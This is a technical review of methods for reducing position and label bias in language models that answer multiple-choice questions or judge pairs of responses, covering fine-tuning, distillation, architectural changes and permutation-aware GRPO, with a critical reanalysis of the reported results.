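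The final judges combine swap augmentation with training on reference answers. The 33B version gave the same verdict in both orders on 91.4% of pairs, compared with 85.8% for GPT-4. A judge can be more consistent than GPT-4, which supplied its training verdicts, because swap augmentation attaches each verdict to the same answer in both orders. Even if GPT-4 chose an answer because of its position, position doesn't help the judge predict that choice.

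The finished 33B judge was 3.4 points more consistent than one given plain training on 100,000 examples, but its agreement with GPT-4 was 1.0 point lower. The 7B judge gained 1.0 point of consistency and lost 2.6 points of agreement. Training with reference answers may explain part of both changes, since these tests included no reference answers.

### Why copies don't penalise a flip

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues point out that this kind of training ignores the requirement that a question should get the same answer in every order. The loss, which training tries to minimise, treats each copy as a separate example. For one question in two orders it is

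−log *P*(right answer | order 1) − log *P*(right answer | order 2)

In the earlier two-option example, the right option has a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, so the model chooses it in only one order. The loss is −log(0.9 × 0.4), or 1.02. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.6 in both orders chooses it both times, but its loss is −log(0.6 × 0.6), which is also 1.02.

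Copies still discourage bias indirectly. In this example, the content preference is 0.90 in log-odds and the push from label and position is 1.30. Removing the push would make both probabilities 0.71 and lower the loss to 0.68, but increasing only the content preference, to 1.5, would lower the loss to 0.66. Training can therefore reduce the loss by teaching the model more about the subject, while the bias remains and determines its answers to questions that are hard for it.

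A model that is wrong in both orders, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.4 each time, has a loss of 1.83, much higher than that of the model that contradicts itself. That is reasonable if the aim is accuracy, but the loss does not reward consistency itself.

### Connecting labels to contents

A model can keep a strong selection bias even after fine-tuning on many multiple-choice questions. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7B and 13B on almost 100,000 MMLU training questions (*Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*). The 7B model trained to produce only the answer's letter scored 54.6% on the test questions. Its score rose to 65.7% when they moved every right answer to A and fell to 45.6% when they moved every one to B.

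They suspect that the training data causes much of this bias, partly because the bias was smaller on CommonsenseQA, whose correct training answers are spread almost evenly over the letters. This is weak evidence, because the models were also much more accurate on CommonsenseQA, and models generally change fewer answers on tests where their accuracy is high. Also, "A" was the least common correct answer in the MMLU training set, at 22.2%, yet the 7B model did best when the correct answer was at A.

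Their main hypothesis is that the bias comes from weak symbol binding, which makes a model default to a particular letter even when it can identify the correct answer. To test this, they compared models trained to produce only the letter with models trained to produce the letter and its content. They measured binding by consistency, the share of a question's possible option orderings for which the model gives its most common answer. In 11 of 12 comparisons, bias and consistency moved in opposite directions.

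This doesn't establish the cause. A model biased toward the letter "A" also has low consistency, even if it connects every letter to its content perfectly. Xue and colleagues offer a proof that the two measures move in opposite directions, but under their formulas, the bias for a single question equals one minus the consistency. The comparisons therefore mostly show that two measures of order sensitivity agree.

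Their training method builds up in three steps. The simplest changes the target from "B" to "B" followed by the content of option B. The loss is the average over all tokens of this target, so if the target is ten tokens long, the letter has only a tenth of the weight. But the letter is the only token that requires the model to answer the question, since it can copy the rest from the prompt.

The next step, a reweighted loss, restores the importance of the letter by adding the term

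β (1 − *p*)^α × (−log *p*)

where *p* is the probability of the right letter, α is 2 and β is 0.1. The factor (1 − *p*)^α concentrates the extra weight on questions where the model is unsure. At a *p* of 0.1 the term is 0.19, at 0.5 it is 0.02, and at 0.9 it is only 0.0001.

The last step, point-wise intelligent feedback, also shows the model what to avoid. For each question, the software takes the content of a wrong option and attaches a random letter to it. In a question that offers "A. grey" and "B. yellow", the negative example could be "A. grey", which is a wrong answer, or "B. grey", which also has the wrong label. The added penalty is

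max(0, ℓ − log λ)

where ℓ is the average log probability of the tokens in the negative example and λ is a small threshold between 0.0001 and 0.1. Once the average probability falls below the threshold, the penalty is zero and training stops pushing it down. The "point-wise" in the name means that each example has its own fixed target, so the loss does not compare a good output with a bad one.

The table shows the MMLU results. "Shift" is the average absolute change in accuracy, in percentage points, when all the right answers move to one letter. Accuracy and consistency are in per cent.

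| Training | 7B: shift | 7B: consistency | 7B: accuracy | 13B: shift | 13B: consistency | 13B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 7.7 | 78.9 | 54.6 | 3.8 | 80.5 | 59.2 |
| Letter and content | 4.7 | 80.5 | 53.8 | 5.6 | 79.8 | 58.6 |
| Reweighted loss | 3.0 | 79.8 | 54.4 | 3.1 | 80.9 | 58.7 |
| Feedback on wrong pairs | 2.7 | 80.8 | 55.0 | 3.0 | 81.0 | 60.0 |

For the 7B model, the shift fell by about two thirds, and most of that drop came from the reweighted loss, before the feedback stage. The 13B model improved much less, with the gap between its best and worst letters narrowing only from 9.8 to 8.0 points. Consistency rose by less than two points in both models, so nearly as many answers still changed after training, and the main effect was to make those changes less lopsided.

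The effect of the feedback also depends on which model it is applied to. When Xue and colleagues applied it directly to the original 7B model, the shift was 7.9 points, no better than training on letters alone. The successful version starts from the model already trained with the reweighted loss, so it gets more training than the versions it is compared with, which may account for some of its gain in accuracy.

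The most informative control was ordinary data augmentation. Xue and colleagues added one randomly shuffled copy of each training question, which took about as much computing time as the feedback. Both methods left the 7B model with a shift of 2.7 points. Its accuracy was 55.0% with feedback and 54.3% with shuffling, a difference of about 100 of the 14,042 test questions. The feedback did better than DPO, a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, which left a shift of 5.0 points.

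They also trained on every possible ordering of the answer options for a small random subset of questions, one twenty-fourth of them in the case of MMLU. This reduced the bias substantially, but they consider the approach impractical because of the computation it requires. That objection applies to expanding the whole training set but not to expanding the subset, since 24 orderings of one twenty-fourth of the questions leave the number of training examples unchanged.

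### Teaching a small model the averaged answers

Averaging over all orders takes 24 runs for a four-option question. Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024), in *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, moved that cost into training. A large model, the teacher, answers each training question in every order, and its averaged probabilities become the target for a small model, the student. The student sees the question in one random order σ, and training minimises

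KL( *P*_average ‖ *P*_student(answer | σ) )

which is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's average. The method needs questions but no answer key.

Because the target is the same in every order, this loss penalises inconsistency directly, unlike training on reordered copies. In the earlier example, the model's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 average to 0.65. A student that reproduced the 0.9 and 0.4 would have a total loss of 0.35 over the two orders, while one that gave 0.6 both times would have a total loss of 0.01. The penalty applies equally when the teacher's averaged answer is wrong, so the student learns those mistakes too.

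Liusie and colleagues tested students with 110 and 330 million parameters on two tasks. The teacher was the chat version of Llama-2-7B for RACE++, a set of reading comprehension questions, and FlanT5-11B for choosing the better of two summaries. Some students also received one answer sampled from the teacher, in a single order, and learned to correct it. The table shows the results for the teachers and for DeBERTa-large, one of the 330-million-parameter students. Sensitivity is the average difference between the answer probabilities in two orders, on a scale from 0 to 1.

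| Model | RACE++: accuracy | RACE++: sensitivity | Summary coherence: accuracy | Summary coherence: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, one order | 61.2% | 0.67 | 61.6% | 0.42 |
| Teacher, all orders averaged | 68.3% | 0 | 68.9% | 0 |
| Student alone | 47.9% | 0.11 | 65.1% | 0.04 |
| Student correcting one teacher answer | 68.1% | 0.25 | 66.1% | 0.03 |

On the summaries, the student working without its teacher did better than the teacher in one order and had almost no order sensitivity, although it is more than 30 times smaller. RACE++ was too hard for it. The other three students, also working without the teacher, scored about 27% on RACE++, hardly better than guessing, though one of them had an order sensitivity of only 0.05.

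When given one sampled answer to correct, the student almost matched the averaged teacher on RACE++. The sampled answers were right only 58.4% of the time on average, so the student had learned a lot about when to change them. But its sensitivity was still 0.25. Some sensitivity is expected, since the sampled answer comes from a teacher given the options in only one order.

The student needed about 30,000 training questions on RACE++ to match the averaged teacher, which took 720,000 teacher runs at 24 per question. The correcting student saves 23 runs per question compared with averaging over all 24 orders, so it makes up for those teacher runs after about 31,000 questions. Compared with rotation, which needs only four runs per question, it saves three and takes 240,000 questions to break even. On summary coherence, about 2,000 training examples were enough, each with only two orders.

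Unlike PriDe and similar corrections, the method also works when the teacher's probabilities are unavailable. Liusie and colleagues sampled written answers from the teacher with the options in random order and trained the student on these answers. On RACE++, using more than 32 samples per question brought no further improvement.

The experiments did not include a student trained on the datasets' correct answers, so it is unclear how much the averaged teacher adds when those answers are available. Training also changes only the small model, so the large one remains as biased as before. Making a general-purpose model unbiased requires applying the same idea to that model itself.

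### Training on inputs without an order

McIlroy-Young and colleagues' set-based prompting hides the order of the options from the model, but it can reduce accuracy, probably because the model was not trained on such inputs. Brown and McIlroy tried to recover the lost accuracy by using LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7B and its chat version on 12,147 MMLU questions in this format.

The software picks the option whose text has the highest average log probability per token. Brown and McIlroy trained for this with a margin loss,

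*L* = max(0, *m* − (*p* − *n*))

where *p* is the score of the right option, *n* is the score of the best wrong option, and *m* is 1.0. The loss reaches zero when the right option leads by 1.0, which means that its typical token is about 2.7 times as probable.

They also tried ordinary cross-entropy, which is −*p*, and accuracy on set-based prompts fell on all three question sets they tested. They attribute the drop to cross-entropy raising the score of the right option without keeping the wrong ones down. For example, if the right option scores −1.0 and the best wrong one −1.3, the model answers correctly. If training then raises these scores to −0.6 and −0.5, cross-entropy improves from 1.0 to 0.6, but the model now picks the wrong option and the margin loss worsens from 0.7 to 1.1.

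Both scores could rise together because all option texts are in the prompt, and learning to copy one may make it easier to copy the others. Brown and McIlroy did not test this explanation directly. It would explain why cross-entropy did not cause the same problem for Xue and colleagues when they trained models to choose a letter. Next-token probabilities add up to 1, so making "B" more probable must make other tokens less probable.

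With the margin loss, accuracy on set-based prompts rose well above that of the untrained model and also exceeded that of a control model trained on the same questions in the usual format. But the MMLU scores are for questions used in training, so they don't show how well the model would answer new MMLU questions. The training and validation losses fell together, which is some evidence against simple memorisation. Accuracy also rose on two question sets not used in training.

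The control is a good test of whether practice on multiple-choice questions alone is enough to make set-based prompting accurate, but it is less useful for choosing between the two kinds of training. Brown and McIlroy compare the trained models on set-based prompts, a format the control was not trained on. The relevant alternative is the control on ordinary prompts, perhaps with its answers averaged over several option orders.

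In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) change the network more deeply and then train it for the new design. As in set-based prompting, the options share a starting position and can't attend to one another. Without this separation, a network given the statements "Paris is great" and "London is awful" would have two words at each position and could not determine which city was awful.

Unlike set-based prompting, Set-LLM removes the causal mask from the prompt, so the question's tokens can attend to the options that follow them. In the next layer, each option can attend to the question and pick up information about the other options. The network can therefore compare the options indirectly, which it cannot do with set-based prompting.

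Egressy and Stühmer used LoRA to fine-tune five Gemma and Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, separately on each of four question sets. They also trained some of the models on about 10,000 general instructions to help them adjust. Their controls were better suited to the purpose than Brown and McIlroy's because they included a Gemma 2B model with its usual design, fine-tuned on the same tasks and tested on ordinary prompts, with and without a majority vote over the orders.

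In the reported tests, Set-LLM matched or beat the ordinary models when the options were in random order. It did much better than they did when a question counted as right only if the model answered it correctly in every order tested. That test favours Set-LLM by design, because its answer can't change with the order, so the random-order comparison is better evidence about accuracy. Guaranteeing the same answer in every order also requires higher numerical precision than usual, because rounding errors can otherwise depend on the order of the calculations. The higher precision makes the model slower.

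### Reducing the variance without labels

Guda and colleagues fine-tune a model on its own inconsistency. They show it each question in up to 24 orders and minimise a version of the PBM, their measure of how much each option's probability varies between orders. They use LoRA with a rank of 1, the smallest possible, and each pass through the training data uses a random sample of just 64 questions. The loss is

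Σ_π [log *P*(*o* | π) − log *P̄*(*o*)]² + λ*H*

where *P̄*(*o*) is the average probability of option *o* over the orders. *H* is the entropy of the answers, which is high when the probabilities are even, and λ is 0.1.

The logarithms make the training signal stronger but give more weight to unlikely options. An option whose probability is 0.02 in one order and 0.01 in another contributes about 35 times as much to the loss as one with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. Much of the training can therefore go into making probabilities consistent for options that the model would never choose.

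The entropy term is meant to stop the model from giving every option the same probability, but at a weight of 0.1 it discourages this only weakly. For the model with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the loss over both options and both orders is about 2.30. If the model gave both options 0.5 instead, the loss would fall to 0.14, which is close to the loss of zero for a confident and consistent model.

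Liusie and colleagues' method doesn't have this weakness, because its target comes from a fixed teacher. If the teacher's average favours an option, a student that gives every option the same probability is penalised. In Guda and colleagues' loss, the average changes with the model, so the model can make the target itself more uniform. Like Liusie and colleagues, Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept a frozen model, in their case a copy of the original, when they trained models on documents in different positions.

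They trained Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-3B on four question sets and compared the trained models with the originals and with three other correction methods. The table shows the average changes for their method and for PriDe.

| Measure | Rank-1 LoRA | PriDe |
|---|---|---|
| PBM | −58% | +188% |
| Changed answers when the order is reversed | −52% | −14% |
| RStd | −8% | −24% |
| CKLD | +93% | +43% |
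| Accuracy | +20% | +42% |

On these figures, the training makes answers more stable and PriDe does more to balance the labels, which fits what each method is designed to do. The accuracy figures are much less certain because PriDe's average gain doesn't match its individual scores.

Guda and colleagues also report two conflicting sets of training results for Phi-2. Its accuracy on ARC after training is 55.9% in one table and 75.5% in others. With the higher set, the average changes across all models are close to the published ones. With the lower set, PBM falls by 45% on average, changed answers fall by 26%, and accuracy rises by only 7%.

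CKLD, which measures how far the shares of each label depart from the answer key, rose on average but fell in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. Most of the average increase comes from Qwen on MedMCQA, where CKLD rose from 0.0006 to 0.0082, which is still very small.

The results for Qwen and Llama, whose scores don't conflict in this way, are more informative than the averages. The last column shows the original model's accuracy when Guda and colleagues averaged its answers over the orders.

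| Model and dataset | PBM | Changed answers | Accuracy | Accuracy with averaging instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TeleQnA | 0.0214 → 0.0182 | 58.7% → 60.9% | 54.6% → 54.4% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, MedMCQA | 0.0577 → 0.0363 | 89.6% → 90.3% | 48.1% → 48.0% | 48.7% |
| Qwen, ARC | 0.0268 → 0.0151 | 20.0% → 18.7% | 80.4% → 80.8% | 83.9% |
| Qwen, QASC | 0.0110 → 0.0031 | 20.6% → 11.9% | 89.5% → 97.0% | 94.7% |
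| Llama, TeleQnA | 0.0053 → 0.0002 | 55.7% → 33.1% | 45.4% → 38.3% | 51.6% |
| Llama, MedMCQA | 0.0167 → 0.0000 | 81.3% → 21.2% | 37.0% → 32.1% | 38.4% |
| Llama, ARC | 0.0091 → 0.0034 | 51.7% → 13.7% | 51.8% → 53.4% | 53.7% |
| Llama, QASC | 0.0046 → 0.0026 | 65.4% → 12.6% | 48.9% → 95.1% | 83.7% |

Qwen's PBM fell on every dataset, but outside QASC it changed its answers about as often as before. Some of the rates of changed answers are hard to believe. For Qwen to score 48% on MedMCQA in each order and still change 90% of its answers, it would have to be right in exactly one order on at least three quarters of the questions.

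On TeleQnA, the telecommunications questions, Llama's PBM fell by 96% while its accuracy dropped by 7.1 points. That drop is only about 26 of the test's 366 questions, but accuracy also fell on the much larger MedMCQA test. Llama's use of the labels on TeleQnA also became more lopsided, with RStd doubling from 0.10 to 0.20 and CKLD rising from 0.09 to 0.31.

A model can have a PBM near zero and still show a stronger preference for certain labels if it gives all the options nearly the same probability, as its MedMCQA results also suggest. A slightly higher probability for one label is then enough to determine its answers to many questions.

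On QASC, by contrast, Llama's accuracy almost doubled even though the training didn't use the correct answers. The model presumably already favoured the correct content, but its preference for certain labels had masked this. Averaging over the orders also raised its accuracy sharply, which supports this explanation.

Guda and colleagues estimate that training costs only $6 to $9 per run. That implies two to three hours, but they list times of about 90 to 140 seconds per dataset. After training, the model answers each question in a single run, while averaging needs a run for every order of the options. But averaging was more accurate in six of the eight combinations in the table, all except the two on QASC, and its answers never depend on the order.

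## Reinforcement learning for the same answer in every order

Training on reordered copies scores each copy separately, so it never penalises a model for changing its answer when the order changes. Reinforcement learning can, because the reward can depend on several answers at once. Most of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024.

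### How GRPO works

GRPO repeats four steps:

1. The model answers the same prompt several times, with some randomness.
2. A rule gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software compares each reward with the group's average.
4. Training makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

The result of step 3 is the answer's advantage,

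*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If six of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. To keep the updates small, training caps the credit for changing an answer's probability in one step and penalises the model for drifting far from its original behaviour.

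If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, the group gives no learning signal. Ordinary GRPO can therefore fail to correct position bias. Suppose a judge always picks the first of two responses. All eight verdicts are right when the better response comes first and wrong when it comes second. Because GRPO treats the two orders as unrelated prompts and compares answers only within each group, all 16 advantages are zero and training doesn't reduce the bias.

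Zheng, Yuan and colleagues call this permutation-blindness. The blindness is only partial, because if the judge sometimes gets the harder order right, GRPO reinforces those verdicts and weakens the bias. But a right answer in one order earns the same reward even when the judge fails in the other.

### Rewarding agreement between orders

Permutation-aware GRPO (PA-GRPO) puts the answers to all the orders it uses for a question into one group. A pair of responses has two orders, so with eight answers to each, the group has 16 answers. For four options, PA-GRPO uses five orders (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC and DCBA), so the group has 40 answers. The first four orders are rotations, and in three of them A comes just before B. The fifth reverses the list, so B comes just before A.

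Each answer receives a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, with adjustments for format (±0.3) and length (±0.1). The method adds a consistency reward, multiplied by a weight λ that is normally 1.

GRPO needs a reward for each answer, but agreement involves at least two answers. The same problem arises in *The Art of Interrogation* (2026), which rewards agreement between answers to a spatial question and to an altered copy of it. For pairs of responses, Zheng and colleagues match the first answer in one order with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on. Both matched answers earn +1 if they pick the same content and −1 if they don't. For four options, an answer earns +1 if it picks the most common content among all 40 answers, and −1 otherwise. If two contents tie for most common, every answer earns −1.

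The table shows a small worked example with two runs per order, where X is the better response. It omits the format and length adjustments.

| Verdict | Accuracy reward | Consistency reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, X listed first: picks X | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Run 1, X listed second: picks X | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Run 2, X listed first: picks X | +1 | −1 | 0 | −0.30 |
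| Run 2, X listed second: picks Y | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.51 |

In run 2, the judge picks the first response in both orders. Its verdict for X is correct but still gets a negative advantage, because its verdict in the other order contradicts it. Under ordinary GRPO, the correct verdict would have had an advantage of zero.

The consistency reward also changes how much it pays to be right. Let *q* be the probability that the matching answer in the other order is right. For a pair of responses, a right answer then earns more than a wrong one by an average of

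2 + 2λ(2*q* − 1)

When λ is 1, this equals 4*q*, so the push towards the right answer is strong on questions the model usually gets right in the other order and very weak on those it usually gets wrong. When λ is 2, it equals 8*q* − 2, which is negative when *q* is below a quarter, so on those questions the wrong answer gets a higher reward than the right one.

### Results on seven benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with LoRA, using response pairs from Chatbot Arena and questions from MMLU's training set. They kept only items on which the untrained Llama changed its answer when the order changed. They trained their ordinary GRPO models with the same training budget and also included the reordered prompts, but treated them as independent samples. All scores for trained models are averages over three training runs.

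Four of the benchmarks test judging and three use four-option questions. PreferenceBench contains response pairs with grading criteria for each prompt, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and TinyMMLU is a sample of 100 MMLU questions. Each cell below gives the consistency, in per cent, of the untrained model, ordinary GRPO and PA-GRPO, in that order.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
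|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 25.2 → 80.6 → 88.0 | 56.3 → 82.5 → 86.4 | 83.4 → 90.6 → 91.6 |
| JudgeBench | 34.8 → 56.1 → 58.3 | 45.5 → 62.6 → 70.0 | 62.1 → 74.2 → 75.2 |
| PreferenceBench | 22.6 → 85.1 → 87.2 | 70.2 → 77.3 → 89.6 | 85.1 → 90.3 → 92.1 |
| RewardBench | 31.5 → 76.9 → 82.7 | 73.8 → 86.7 → 88.9 | 84.3 → 91.4 → 92.1 |
| GPQA | 40.0 → 55.6 → 57.2 | 48.2 → 63.2 → 72.4 | 59.9 → 74.3 → 75.1 |
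| ARC | 82.5 → 92.1 → 92.9 | 94.7 → 97.2 → 97.5 | 97.2 → 98.1 → 98.3 |
| TinyMMLU | 68.9 → 77.9 → 81.9 | 79.6 → 83.7 → 88.6 | 86.0 → 91.4 → 91.8 |

The next table gives accuracy in the same form.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 59.6 → 75.7 → 77.6 | 71.2 → 78.1 → 78.8 | 78.5 → 81.0 → 81.4 |
| JudgeBench | 35.0 → 48.2 → 57.1 | 43.9 → 50.4 → 60.1 | 55.4 → 61.4 → 59.4 |
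| PreferenceBench | 60.8 → 82.2 → 86.2 | 82.3 → 82.9 → 88.9 | 84.9 → 89.1 → 90.2 |
| RewardBench | 60.5 → 70.9 → 71.0 | 79.3 → 86.8 → 84.4 | 85.4 → 88.2 → 90.5 |
| GPQA | 27.3 → 29.5 → 32.1 | 32.5 → 40.4 → 42.3 | 40.4 → 53.2 → 54.1 |
| ARC | 73.0 → 89.0 → 89.3 | 90.5 → 94.6 → 95.0 | 94.5 → 95.3 → 96.0 |
| TinyMMLU | 54.2 → 67.3 → 67.9 | 67.4 → 56.6 → 73.2 | 76.5 → 85.2 → 86.8 |

PA-GRPO produces more consistent answers than ordinary GRPO in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, but the difference is usually small. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, ordinary GRPO produces about 90% of the rise in consistency for Llama and Qwen3-32B, and 68% for Qwen3-8B.

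In seven of the 21 combinations, PA-GRPO was less accurate than the best of the five methods Zheng and colleagues compared it with. The largest shortfall was 2.8 points, for Qwen3-32B on JudgeBench, where Xue and colleagues' feedback method did best. On RewardBench, PA-GRPO fell short for all three models, by 2.7, 2.4 and 0.3 points.

One of the figures supporting PA-GRPO can't be right. Ordinary GRPO supposedly cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on TinyMMLU to 56.6%. But the model's most common answer was right on 76% of the questions, and on average it gave its most common answer in 83.7% of the orders. Even if the model gave its most common answer in all 24 orders whenever that answer was wrong, its accuracy would be at least 59.7%.

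A judging example shows the kind of error that can remain after ordinary GRPO training. The prompt asks why a healthy man might go to the hospital every day, and why the question is interesting. The model trained with ordinary GRPO chose "Answer A" in both orders. In the second order, it wrote that Answer B was more specific and might be more detailed, but it chose A for its "structure". The PA-GRPO model chose the same content both times.

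### How much comes from reasoning

Comparing against the untrained models' scores overstates the gains from either kind of training, because untrained Llama answered immediately while the PA-GRPO model first reasoned step by step. A separate comparison on MT-Bench shows how much difference the reasoning makes.

| Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answers at once | 59.6% | 25.2% |
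| Untrained, reasons first | 68.7% | 68.2% |
| PA-GRPO, answers at once | 75.1% | 85.5% |
| PA-GRPO, reasons first | 77.6% | 88.0% |

Asking the untrained model to reason raised consistency by 43.0 points out of a total rise of 62.8, which suggests that most of the gain comes from the prompt rather than from reinforcement learning. If the ordinary GRPO model also reasoned first, as it did in the hospital example, its training added 12.4 points and the permutation-aware parts added the remaining 7.4.

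The split between training and reasoning depends on which is counted first, though. The PA-GRPO model is nearly as consistent when it answers without reasoning first, so training can largely replace the reasoning. That is useful because reasoning takes time on every question.

### Do the permutation-aware parts help?

Zheng and colleagues added the two parts of their method to ordinary GRPO one at a time. The averages below cover all seven benchmarks.

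| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench consistency | Average consistency | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 80.6% | 74.9% | 66.1% |
| With the consistency reward | 83.1% | 76.0% | 65.9% |
| With the average over all orders | 84.2% | 76.2% | 66.7% |
| With both (PA-GRPO) | 88.0% | 78.3% | 68.7% |

The average over all orders helps by itself, which is surprising. Subtracting the same number from the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the expected direction of training, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 and can't all rise together. A different average should mainly change the noise in the updates and, through the standard deviation, how much each question counts.

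*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on a different task, with a 9-billion-parameter model that reasoned about relations such as "in front of" and "behind". Pooling all 16 answers to a problem into one group lowered the stability of the model's answers by 0.7 points in one training run and raised it by 0.2 in another. Changing only the random seed changed stability by 1.3 to 2.8 points, so the effect of pooling was no larger than the variation between seeds. The same was true of an added reward for agreement.

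Zheng and colleagues used a different task and different models, so this doesn't refute their results. But gains of one or two points are about as large as the differences between seeds in that test, and they don't report how much their own three runs varied. The combined gain of 7.4 points on MT-Bench is harder to attribute to chance.

The consistency weight had a modest effect. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 increased average consistency from 76.6% to 78.3%. Raising it to 2 lowered accuracy on all seven benchmarks, by 0.3 to 1.5 points, and didn't improve average consistency. The drop in accuracy fits the calculation above, in which a weight of 2 rewards wrong answers on the hardest questions. Training on all 24 orders instead of five raised consistent accuracy on TinyMMLU from 75% to 77%, a difference of two questions, but took nearly five times as much computation.

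### A score below chance

Untrained Llama scores 35.0% on JudgeBench, which is odd because guessing between two responses would give 50%. One possible cause is that the scoring software could not find a verdict in some answers, which count as wrong in either order.

The published figures allow a partial check of Llama's reported accuracy. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) notes that a judge that reverses its verdict when the answers are swapped is right in exactly one order. Llama was right in both orders on 6.1% of the pairs and inconsistent on 65.2%, so its accuracy should be 6.1 + 65.2/2 = 38.7%. The reported accuracy is 3.7 points lower, which means that at least 7.4% of the pairs lacked a readable verdict in one order.

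Leaving out only those missing verdicts would raise accuracy to about 36%. But the software may also have counted a pair as agreement when both answers were unreadable. Llama was scored as agreeing with itself without being right on 28.7% of the pairs. If none of those pairs had a readable verdict, about 52% of its readable answers were right, which is close to guessing.

An independent test makes this explanation more likely. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the same untrained model on 350 of JudgeBench's 620 pairs. It was 67.4% accurate in one order and 42.3% in the other, an average of 54.9%. To average 35.0% over all 620 pairs, the model would have to score about 9% on the other 270.

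Their figures also suggest that some verdicts are missing. The model was right in exactly one order on about 45% of the pairs but reversed its verdict on only 37.4%, so nearly 8% of the pairs have a right verdict in one order and apparently none in the other.

Some of the 22-point gain on JudgeBench therefore probably comes from the model learning to state its verdict in the required format, which the training rewards directly. Ordinary GRPO used the same format reward, so this affects the comparison with the untrained model more than the comparison between the two methods.

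The JudgeBench scores reported for the model trained with PA-GRPO contradict each other. The model was right in both orders on 32.4% of the pairs and inconsistent on 41.7%. Even if it was right in one order on every inconsistent pair, its accuracy would be only 53.3%, but the reported figure is 57.1%. At 53.3%, its lead over ordinary GRPO would be 5.1 points instead of 8.9.

On MT-Bench, the untrained model's figures add up exactly to its reported accuracy, and at most 3% of the pairs could have had two unreadable answers. Missing verdicts therefore account for almost none of the gain on that benchmark.

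### J1 and the reward for being right twice

Whitehouse and colleagues used GRPO to train J1, a family of judges that reason before giving a verdict. The 22,000 training pairs needed no human preference labels. For 17,000 chat prompts, a model wrote the worse response by answering a distorted version of the prompt. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response reached a wrong answer.

They put both orders of each pair in the same training batch and tried a strict reward of 1 if the judge is right in both orders and 0 otherwise. If *q* is again the chance of being right in the other order, a right verdict earns *q* on average and a wrong one earns nothing, a difference of *q*. With PA-GRPO's default reward, the difference is 4*q*. Because GRPO rescales rewards, the two rules push a judge in much the same direction.

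The table compares versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge, all based on Llama-3.1-8B. PPE Correctness has 12,700 response pairs from tests with checkable answers. The figures are in per cent.

| Judge | PPE: right in both orders | PPE: flips or ties | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.2 | 44.1 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| J1, one random order per pair | 38.3 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
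| J1, both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| J1, both orders, strict reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 26.0 |
| J1, scoring one response at a time | 53.8 | 9.4 | 57.7 | 8.0 |

On PPE, training on both orders did not reduce flips, but the strict reward cut them by 8.1 points and lowered average accuracy by only half a point. PPE has so many pairs that chance in the test set can't explain a difference that large, though differences between training runs might explain part of it. The PPE result is better evidence for an order-dependent reward than the PA-GRPO ablation is. On JudgeBench, the strict reward reduced flips by only 1.7 points, or six pairs.

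Whitehouse and colleagues nevertheless trained their main J1 models without the strict reward. The 70-billion-parameter version still flipped on 21.9% of the PPE pairs.

The judge in the last row scores each response separately, from 0 to 10, and training rewards it when the better response gets the higher score. Order can't affect the scores, but the judge can give both responses the same one.

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that this judge outperforms the pairwise ones, and by the strict measure it does. But its advantage on PPE nearly disappears if a tie counts as half a point, the expected score of a coin toss. Its accuracy is then 53.8 + 4.7 = 58.5%, against 58.3% for the pairwise judge with the strict reward. It also picks the wrong response regardless of order more often, on 36.8% of pairs against 27.4%. A user who runs both orders can see from the pairwise judge's flips which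 verdicts are unreliable.

### Later judges

Most judges still learn from a reward that ignores the order of the responses. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes GRPO-style training that rewards only the correctness of the verdict as the dominant method. The "position" in its title refers to places in the judge's output, not to response order.

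*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO to make a judge's pairwise verdicts agree with its separate scores. This agreement rose from 60.6% for the base model to 65.5% after the full training. The reward, as described, checks each output against reference scores or labels, so it mostly rewards accuracy. An earlier training stage addresses order with pairs of better and worse judgments, but the paper reports no test with the answers swapped, so the effect on position bias is unknown.

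*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* applies reinforcement learning to twelve kinds of bias, including position bias. It reports that the training reduces judgment biases and largely preserves the judge's general ability.

A judge can also become fairly consistent without being rewarded for consistency. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to write out a discussion among several imagined evaluators before its verdict. The rewards cover the verdict, the quality of the discussion, its efficiency and its format. On JudgeBench, the model gave the same verdict in both orders for 82.6% of the pairs and the correct verdict in both orders for 68.0%. CompassJudger2-7B, another judge trained partly by reinforcement learning, reached 75.2% and 49.7%.

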